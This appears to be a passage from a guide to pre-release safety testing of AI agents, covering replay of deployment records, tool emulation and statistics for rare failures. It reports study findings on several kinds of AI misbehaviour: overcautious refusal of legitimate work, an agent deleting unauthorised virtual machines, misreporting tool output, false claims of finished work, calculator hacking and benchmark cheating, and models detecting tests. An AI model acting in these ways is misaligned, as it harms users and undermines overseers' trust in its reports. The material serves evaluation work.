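Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured the gap between what agents know about risks and how they act by keeping the scenario the same and changing what they asked the model to do. They collected 328 risky trajectories from agents working with emulated tools and made three tests from each.

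| Test | What the model receives | How it passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking their importance | Says the action is risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | The full trajectory, with tool calls and results | Says the trajectory is risky | 60.3–88.4% |
| Execution | The trajectory up to the point before the risky action | Continues without any risk | 4.8–25.6% |

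The order of the results is informative, but the size of the gap depends partly on the design. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on the first two tests. The researchers also chose the scenarios because agents had already acted dangerously in them, so the low pass rates on the third test are unsurprising. A run passed that test only if a model judge gave it the highest of four safety scores.

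Tang and colleagues suggest that the gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it may exist because developers do most safety training on conversations rather than agent tasks. They found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in more capable models. But they tested only a few models, released between 2023 and early 2025, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

The researchers also tested whether safety guidelines in the prompt helped. With them, the pass rate on the execution test rose from 15.6% to 69.2% for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 4.9% to 16.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers then had the same model review each proposed action, using a short summary of the situation, before the agent could carry it out. With this check, pass rates ranged from 45.4% to 79.6%. This suggests that a model that makes a risky call may still recognise the risk when asked to review it, and that developers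 can make use of this gap.

What a model writes while acting can also be misleading. In an experiment by Nawal and colleagues, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira had seen the same pattern, but Nawal and colleagues found it with plain requests, so it doesn't depend on wording meant to get past a refusal. Nawal and colleagues also trained the models to refuse harmful requests in text, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points in three models that could still use the tool normally. The training damaged ordinary tool use to varying degrees in the other four, so they treat the result as a pilot.

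### Using the results with another model or tool set

An effect measured on one model can disappear or reverse on another. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, the harmful operation lowered Llama 3.2 3B's fetch rate by 40 points and raised Mistral-7B's by 6. The operation also had the largest effect of the three parts in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is some evidence that the ranking holds more widely, but the effect ranged from 23 to 51 points. The tool could only read web pages, and the researchers say their conclusions don't extend to agents that choose between tools or make payments.

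More recent tests also give reason to measure prompt changes separately for each model. CheatBench measures how often agents take improper shortcuts. Its co-author Mantas Mazeika told IT Brew, in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour. The benchmark's cheating rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, so an instruction that works for one may do little for the other.

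Pressure can also cause the opposite mistake, refusing legitimate work. Techno-Science's *Sous pression, les IA scientifiques prennent une mauvaise décision sur trois* reports on IntegrityBench, a June 2026 test of 18 recent model variants on questions of scientific integrity. At the highest of five pressure levels, the models made the wrong choice in about one critical decision in three. Direct pressure to break the rules made them more likely to comply, while indirect pressure could make them refuse legitimate work. For the accounts assistant, each urgent scenario should be paired with one in which the urgent payment is correct. If Brandt Paper really will stop deliveries at noon and invoice 327 is open, the assistant should pay it.

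If the reminder to check the ledger was the reason for letting the assistant pay without approval, the tester should run any new model with and without that reminder. The urgent wording should come from real messages from staff and suppliers. A supplier's third payment reminder on a Friday afternoon is a better test of this assistant than an invented threat from the board, even though the threat may produce a more dramatic result.

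## Replaying records of real use with the new model

Records of real use also show how often each kind of request comes in, which invented scenarios can't. A developer whose assistant is already in service can give its past conversations to a new model and count how often the new model goes wrong, to try to estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. Most of the tests described so far can't provide such an estimate.

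Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and check it against OpenAI's own releases. They work at OpenAI, which holds the private conversations the method needs, so outsiders can't repeat the main results.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Call the new model $X$ and the model now in service $Y$.

1. Sample from recent conversations with $Y$ at random, so that common requests appear as often as they do in real use. Cut each conversation just after a message from the user and discard everything that follows.
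2. Give the remaining part to $X$, which writes the next reply. For an agent, this includes every tool call it makes before it answers.
3. Have a model search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then fix the judge's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations with $X$ and compare the results with the forecast.

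Let $r_c(X \to Y)$ be the share of replies in misbehaviour category $c$ when $X$ continues $Y$'s conversations, and $r_c(X)$ the share once $X$ is in service. The method uses the first as an estimate of the second. Williams and colleagues usually measure the error as a ratio:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)}, \frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to Y)}\right).$$

If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two.

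The replay covers only one reply. If the accounts assistant answers the request to pay Hollis by asking which supplier the receptionist means, the replay ends there, and the tester doesn't learn what the assistant would do with her answer. The researchers say simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. The earlier turns also come from the old model. If that model opened the ledger before each payment, the new one might copy the habit from the conversation and look more careful than it is.

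The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from developers who build on OpenAI's models. The main results therefore describe consumer chat, where the model has tools such as a web browser but usually can't make payments. The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful or sensitive content, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as misreporting what a tool returned.

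### Predicting whether a problem will grow

The researchers compared the replay with a set of hard prompts that OpenAI already used for release decisions, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The set covers only nine of the categories, all types of disallowed content. Across three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

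The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% figure but doesn't mention that it covers only these nine categories. When the researchers included every category that changed by that much, the replay was right in 84% of cases.

Much of the gap between 92% and 54% also comes from one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The extremism result still counts against the hard prompts, but the replay's advantage in the other categories is modest. If small changes are counted too, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

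### Predicting the rate itself

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, whose predecessor was GPT-5.2. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents a tool's output | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims to have finished work that it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
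| Presents as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result for anyone interested in tools. The rate tripled, and the forecast came within 5% of it.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, so forecasts can correlate well with real rates just by ranking the common kinds above the rare ones.

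A harder comparison is with the simplest possible forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The researchers scored both forecasts with a measure they had chosen in advance. If the judge flags $K$ of $N$ real replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right].$$

A lower loss means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The replay had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the study found no overall gain over assuming the previous rate. This result depended on a few categories. The replay did much better on misreported tool output but worse on false statements by almost the same amount. Calculator hacking, the behaviour in the last row of the table, accounted for most of the remaining difference in average loss.

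The replay had less error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group because developers most need to know about the larger changes. That is reasonable, but a developer learns which categories belong to that group only after the release.

OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The main findings use the second set, which came from a version of the method that didn't exist when OpenAI had to decide whether to release the model. The March forecasts didn't clearly beat either the previous rate or the hard prompts.

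The paper reports that the team also found two mistakes in the comparison figures after seeing the results. In one, someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a much worse forecast than it was. The replay had appeared to forecast slightly better than the previous rate, but it no longer did after the corrections.

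### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a new kind of failure that OpenAI hadn't been looking for. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI called this *calculator hacking*. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

When Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their automated search found the behaviour, and they conclude that it would have been discovered before release. This is encouraging because such a search can find failures that nobody anticipated. But it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

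A judge is also less reliable with misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. For its April 2026 GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI tested the judge it uses to rate the severity of misbehaviour by coding agents. It removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour in turn and had the judge rerate examples of that kind. The judge still gave 95% of the severe cases at least the second-highest of the ratings in normal use, but it rated fewer than half of them as severe. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read the runs rated severe, so they could miss many new kinds of failure. To catch these, developers should also read a sample of the runs with milder ratings.

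The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The prediction implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay itself. Comparing this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations showed how much the choice of conversations mattered. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

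Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they say they have fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives some idea of how accurate the improved version is. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonest and similar behaviour. Several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance.

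OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, the fifth step of the method, because it had changed its pipeline so much since making them. A developer who improves the replay should therefore keep the old version working until the real results are available.

### Replaying tool calls

To replay an agent's work, the tester needs more than the old conversation, because each tool result depends on files, messages or services that have since changed. The tester often can't restore all of them. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

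Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool emulator and gave it four aids. The right-hand column shows what each aid would mean for the accounts assistant.

| Aid | How the emulator uses it | Accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The original trajectory | Returns the recorded result for an identical call and a plausible variation for a similar one | The recorded searches, ledger look-ups and payments |
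| The code as it stood at the time | Runs commands in an isolated copy and returns what happens | The mailbox and ledger as they stood when the request arrived |
| A database of past calls and responses | Looks up what a tool's responses normally look like | Earlier responses from `pay_invoice`, including its errors |
| Read-only access to network services | Checks what a request would probably have returned | Read-only look-ups in outside services, such as a supplier's delivery records |

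The original trajectory also lets the emulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that was down for a minute. The researchers think this may matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

Read-only access needs some care, because a live service returns today's data. In the live ledger, for example, invoice 327 would already be paid.

The researchers tested the emulator on about 120,000 trajectories from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recorded while OpenAI employees used it. They used only tasks whose code they could restore completely, so the sample may underrepresent tasks that depended heavily on outside systems. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, and GPT-5.5 replayed the last turn of each. Another copy of GPT-5.4 was then given the start of a task with two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked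 the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs when the emulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the emulator had all four, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### What a convincing simulation proves

Suppose the discriminator, the model that has to pick the real run, recognises the simulation with certainty in a share $d$ of the pairs and guesses in the rest. It will then choose the simulation in a share

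$$w = \frac{1-d}{2}$$

of all pairs. A result of 11.6% corresponds to recognising about 77% of the simulations, and 49.5% to recognising about 1%. The aids clearly made the simulated runs much harder for GPT-5.4 to recognise.

Another discriminator might do better. GPT-5.4 served as both emulator and discriminator, and the researchers adjusted the instructions for both roles over eight rounds. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator for its next two system cards, and it picked the simulation in 42% of pairs in July and 42.6% in September. Under the same assumption, it recognised about 15% of the simulations. The models under test had also changed, so a better discriminator may not fully explain the difference.

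The discriminator also checks only whether a result looks plausible. If the emulator accepts a duplicate payment, as the `pay_invoice` mock did, no reader of the two transcripts could detect the mistake without knowing how the real payment software works.

An average over ordinary tasks can hide poor results in the cases that matter most, such as when the new model does something harmful that its predecessor never did. Williams and colleagues point out that the original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a very different path. A new harmful action departs from the original trajectory, so the emulator has less to base its response on.

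The result also doesn't prove that the tested model mistakes the replay for real use. In September, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, although several models had produced that traffic.

Comparing the rates of misbehaviour gives better evidence than the 49.5%, because the method is supposed to forecast those rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, OpenAI found rates that were "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones.

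### Forecasts for coding agents

OpenAI now uses these replays to test its coding agents before a launch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted more severe misbehaviour (actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to) than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of the model's use inside OpenAI then showed increases of a similar size. That supports the forecast, but OpenAI wasn't relying only on records of the old model, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an earlier version of Sol.

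One case from the monitoring resembles a mistake the accounts assistant might make. A user had authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. A person writing test scenarios might not have thought of this case.

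In September, OpenAI had Sol and Astra each continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The judge flagged severe misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a difference too large to be chance. Both models faced the same tasks and emulator, so many of the replay's faults should affect them equally. But the total hides a change in the other direction, as it did when Nubank changed models. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

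OpenAI cautions that the results reflect use by its own staff more than use by customers, who may give the agent different work.

### Replaying a pilot

A small developer can use the same method with records from a pilot. Suppose the company runs the accounts assistant for two months, with a person approving every payment, and collects 400 requests. When a new model comes out, the developer can replay these requests as follows.

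1. For each request, restore the mailbox and ledger to the moment it arrived. This is only possible if the company saved them during the pilot or can rebuild them from dated entries.
2. Have the old model replay the requests, and compare its mistakes with those in the original records. If it made three wrong payments in the pilot and makes 20 in the replay, the developer has to repair the replay first.
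3. Have the new model replay the same requests, with the same mock for `pay_invoice` and the same judge.
4. Compare the two replays with each other, because the mock's faults affect both.
5. Read every run in which the new model made a payment that the old one didn't.

The developer should remove personal data from the records, but doing so can create errors. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details had led its judge to report false statements where there were none. In the accounts records, each bank account needs the same invented number everywhere it appears. If Brandt Paper's account ends in 7702 in the ledger but 4415 in the supplier's message, a careful assistant will stop and ask about the mismatch, and the replay will make it look less useful than it is.

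A pilot may also differ from later use. Staff may give a new assistant only simple requests, or word their requests more carefully because they know a colleague will check the payment. The work also changes with the seasons. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers suggest using the most recent records. It also makes sense for an accounts department to keep some records from the end of the financial year.

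With only 400 requests, the replay will probably miss any mistake that happens once in several thousand.

### Public chats as a substitute

A developer without any records could use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private conversations. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to base a release on.

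Most of these conversations are short exchanges with a chatbot. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about 67% of their sample had at most two user messages. They also report that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting tool output, than in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, so they probably calculated the two averages differently. Either way, the errors were largest for the behaviour that matters most to developers of agents.

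Public chats could still help with an early choice between models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. The researchers acknowledge that their judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second OpenAI judge produced nearly the same order, but this doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

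None of these conversations contains a ledger or a request to pay a supplier. The developer has no past records to replay for the accounts assistant's first release, and has to rely on scenarios from a generator or the bookkeeper until a pilot produces records.

The same problem arises whenever the company adds a tool. Suppose it gives the assistant `add_supplier`, which creates a new entry in the ledger. The developer can replay the old requests with this tool available and see whether the assistant adds suppliers nobody asked for. But the old records contain no requests to add a supplier, because staff knew the assistant couldn't do it.

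## What a number of clean runs shows

Suppose the new model replays all 400 requests from the pilot without a wrong payment. Each replay is then a *clean run*, meaning that the judge found no unsafe tool call in it. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that fails once in a thousand runs would get through 400 without a failure about two times in three. The developer can calculate how high the rate could be before 400 clean runs would be surprising.

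### The limit after no failures

Let $p$ be the probability that a run is unsafe. If $n$ runs are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For the 400 replayed requests, the limit is about 0.75%, or one wrong payment in 134 requests.

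The table applies the formula to a busier agent, such as one that answers a bank's customers 50,000 times a day.

| Clean runs | Upper limit | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 7,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 2,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | one every two days |

According to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a limit of one in 100,000 requires exactly 299,572 runs without a failure.

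The 95% means that a tester who uses this formula for many agents will set the limit too low for at most one in 20 of them. It isn't the probability that this particular agent's rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. A higher confidence level requires more clean runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automatic controllers, uses 90%, so 45 clean runs are enough for a limit of 5%. At 95%, the tester would need 59.

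Clean runs are weak evidence about failures much rarer than the limit. Kaur compares two models, one that fails in 0.1% of runs and one that fails in 0.05%. In a test of 520 runs, the worse model has a 59% chance of a clean result and the better one a 77% chance, so a clean result hardly helps to tell them apart.

The limit also applies only to the kind of run sampled. 300 clean runs of the Brandt Paper scenario give the developer a limit for that scenario but not for Hollis. To get a limit for ordinary use, the developer needs a random sample of ordinary requests, which replay can supply.

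### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Suppose the 300 clean runs came from 30 scenarios, each run ten times. If the assistant asks which Hollis the receptionist means on the first run, it will probably ask on the other nine, so those nine add less information than nine new scenarios would. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a rough guide, replaces $n$ with an effective number of runs:

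$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $r$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If $r$ is 0, repeats are as informative as new scenarios, and if $r$ is 1, they add nothing. With $r = 0.5$, the 300 runs count as $300/5.5$, or about 55, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5.3%.

Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure probability and those probabilities follow a beta distribution. In this example, with the same correlation, the limit is the solution of

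$$\left[\prod_{j=1}^{10}\left(1 - \frac{p}{j}\right)\right]^{30} = 0.05,$$

which is about 3.4%. The quick correction is too pessimistic here, but either answer is several times the original 1%.

The tester can't estimate $r$ from the clean runs, because every result is the same, but can estimate it from an earlier version of the assistant that sometimes failed. The cautious alternative is to set $r$ to 1 and count 30 scenarios as 30 runs, which gives a limit of 9.5%.

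Published results don't always include enough detail to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. It reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, but the testers sampled five responses per prompt. A user receives only one response, so the relevant rate is the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which readers can't work out from the card.

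Repeated runs are still useful for finding scenarios in which an agent fails only some of the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each prompt and labelled the prompt by the majority. A single answer matched that label 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95% of the time. The paper recommends at least three answers per prompt, but a majority is the wrong standard for payments, because the assistant that paid invoice 311 again in 6 of 50 runs would almost always be labelled "safe".

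A developer who can do 300 runs and wants to estimate the overall failure rate should use 300 different requests, once each. Repeating a request makes more sense for a few scenarios in which a failure would do serious damage.

### The chance that every run succeeds

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of consistency that other benchmarks have since adopted. In their tests, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The measure, *pass^k*, is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

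$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no failure. For the assistant that handled the Brandt Paper invoice correctly in 44 of 50 runs, the estimate for $k = 8$ is 33%. Even at an 88% success rate, the company would have only a one-in-three chance of getting through eight such requests without paying a bill twice.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that *at least one* of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits programming tasks where automatic tests can identify a successful attempt. It doesn't suit tasks such as making payments, because a company can't make the same payment several times and keep only the best attempt.

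GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt, but its chance of completing a task on all eight attempts (pass^8) was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because the agent completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Repeated runs of one scenario are correlated for the same reason.

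Newer models are better but still inconsistent. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of longer tasks in real software products, GPT-5.5 completed 83.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 57.6% all three times. For Kimi K3, which had the best average, the figures were 87.6% and 58.8%. These scores count any incomplete task as a failure, even if the model did no harm. To use pass^k for safety, a tester would instead count every clean run as a success.

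pass^k depends on the conditions of the test, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench neither varies those conditions nor makes tools fail. It also depends on the judge, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their check of the final database can pass an agent that broke the shop's rules.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose 5 of 1,000 runs are unsafe, and the judge correctly labels 91.5% of both the unsafe and the safe runs.

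| | Flagged as unsafe | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 unsafe runs | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 995 safe runs | 84.6 | 910.4 |

On average, the judge flags about 89 runs, of which about 5 are unsafe and 85 are false alarms. A developer who reported the flagged share as the failure rate would give 8.9%, when the true rate is 0.5%.

Subtracting the expected 85 false alarms wouldn't solve the problem, because their number would typically vary by about nine from one set of 1,000 runs to the next, which is more than the number of real failures. A person needs to read every flagged run, and 89 is manageable.

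Reading the flagged runs removes the false alarms but not the misses. If the judge catches a share $s$ of unsafe runs, a tester who finds no failure has a limit on $p \times s$ rather than on $p$. The limit on the true rate is therefore

$$\frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s}.$$

With $s = 0.915$ and 300 runs, the limit rises only from 1% to 1.1%. If the judge catches half of the unsafe runs, it rises to 2%. A judge's overall accuracy does not show what share of unsafe runs it catches, since a judge that labelled all 1,000 runs safe would be 99.5% accurate and catch none. To measure $s$, the tester can mix known failures into the runs, such as trajectories that pay invoice 311 twice, and count how many the judge flags. The mix should include subtle failures, because a judge may catch every duplicate payment and miss most payments to the wrong account.

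### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A count of clean runs doesn't distinguish a request that nearly caused a wrong payment from one that never would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the elicitation probability of each request in a small test, then use the highest estimates to forecast the highest probability among many more requests. Their method has five steps.

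1. Draw $m$ requests from the same source as the requests expected in real use, and estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests that score at least $\psi$, and fit the straight line $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$.
4. The riskiest of $n$ requests should be roughly the one-in-$n$ request, so set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score: $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$.
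5. Convert the score back to a probability, $e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The theory allows three shapes for the upper end of a distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that makes this line straight.

This simplified example uses two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 requests, the one-in-100 request causes a wrong payment once in a million runs, and the one-in-1,000 request does so once in 10,000 runs. With a straight line through these points, $-\ln p$ falls by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

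| Request | $-\ln p$ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |

If the tester had run each of the 1,000 requests once, every run would almost certainly have been clean. Yet the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 requests would cause a wrong payment about once in 60 runs.

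Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They generated 100,000 requests for each topic, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared each forecast with the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

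The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but a forecast of one in a million instead of one in a thousand could still change a decision about release.

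Estimating a one-in-a-million probability by repetition takes millions of runs, so in the main tests the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, which they could do without generating any text. This leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test with answers generated by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasting method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any request would have an elicitation probability above one half. A tester with access to an agent's token probabilities could calculate the chance of one exact `pay_invoice` call, but many different searches and calls can lead to a wrong payment.

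Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. Their "deployment" was more requests from the same generator. In an accounts department, the distribution can shift within a week. A forecast based on October's invoices applies to similar invoices, but not to the first credit note from a new supplier or to a thief who keeps changing an email until it works.

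### Later work on rare failures

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) replace the shortcut with an estimate that covers every harmful answer. They make the model misbehave more often by altering its internal activity, then collect its answers. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs. Suppose an altered assistant makes a wrong payment in 100 of 500 runs, and each of those 100 runs is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate for the original is then $100/(500 \times 2{,}000)$, or one in 10,000. In their tests, this technique, called *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

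The same study shows how misleading a single answer can be. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Ordinary rewording could also change a request's risk. For one request to Phi-4, a small open model, rewording raised the estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. Thousands of runs of one wording of the Hollis request may therefore reveal little about how the model will respond when the next receptionist words it differently.

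Angell and colleagues then forecast the risk of unseen requests and report that their forecasts were accurate. However, they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random into a test set and a "deployment" set, so most of the unseen requests were rewordings of ones already in the test set. The deployment set was also only a little over twice as large as the test set. This made the forecast easier than those of Jones and colleagues, and neither group compared its forecasts with failures in a real service. Angell and colleagues' method also needs the model's weights, and their experiments tested models without tools on single questions.

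Other papers look for more efficient ways to measure rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates, which also require access to the model's internals, could feed the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its runs on inputs likely to cause mistakes and corrects for this afterwards. It found that the failure rates of models with more than 99.9% accuracy on the same tasks could differ by a factor of 2.4.

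In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often prompts lead to severe behaviour, using only the model's answers. They start with random prompts, keep the share that produced the worst behaviour, search for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and 30% of the prompts after two rounds produce severe behaviour, the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.3\%$. They tested the method on extremely long answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models. Because the prompts come from an artificial distribution, the researchers say that the results shouldn't be read as rates in real use. Developers could use the estimates to compare models, although they change with the distribution.

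A line fitted to a few extreme values may also be unreliable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) finds that a related way of fitting extreme test scores can produce false positives. It recommends choosing several checks in advance, including whether the result changes when the analyst includes more or fewer extreme values. A tester using the method of Jones and colleagues could fit separate lines to the top 5, 10 and 20 scores, and distrust the forecast if the three lines differ widely.

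### Setting release thresholds

Whether 300 clean runs are enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. If the accounts assistant will handle 6,000 payments a year, the company could decide how many failures of each kind it can tolerate in a year and work out from that how many clean runs it needs.

| Failure | Tolerable number | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
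| Asks staff a needless question | 300 a year | 5% | 59 |
| Pays a genuine supplier twice | 6 a year | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| Pays a stranger's account | 1 in ten years | 1 in 60,000 | about 180,000 |

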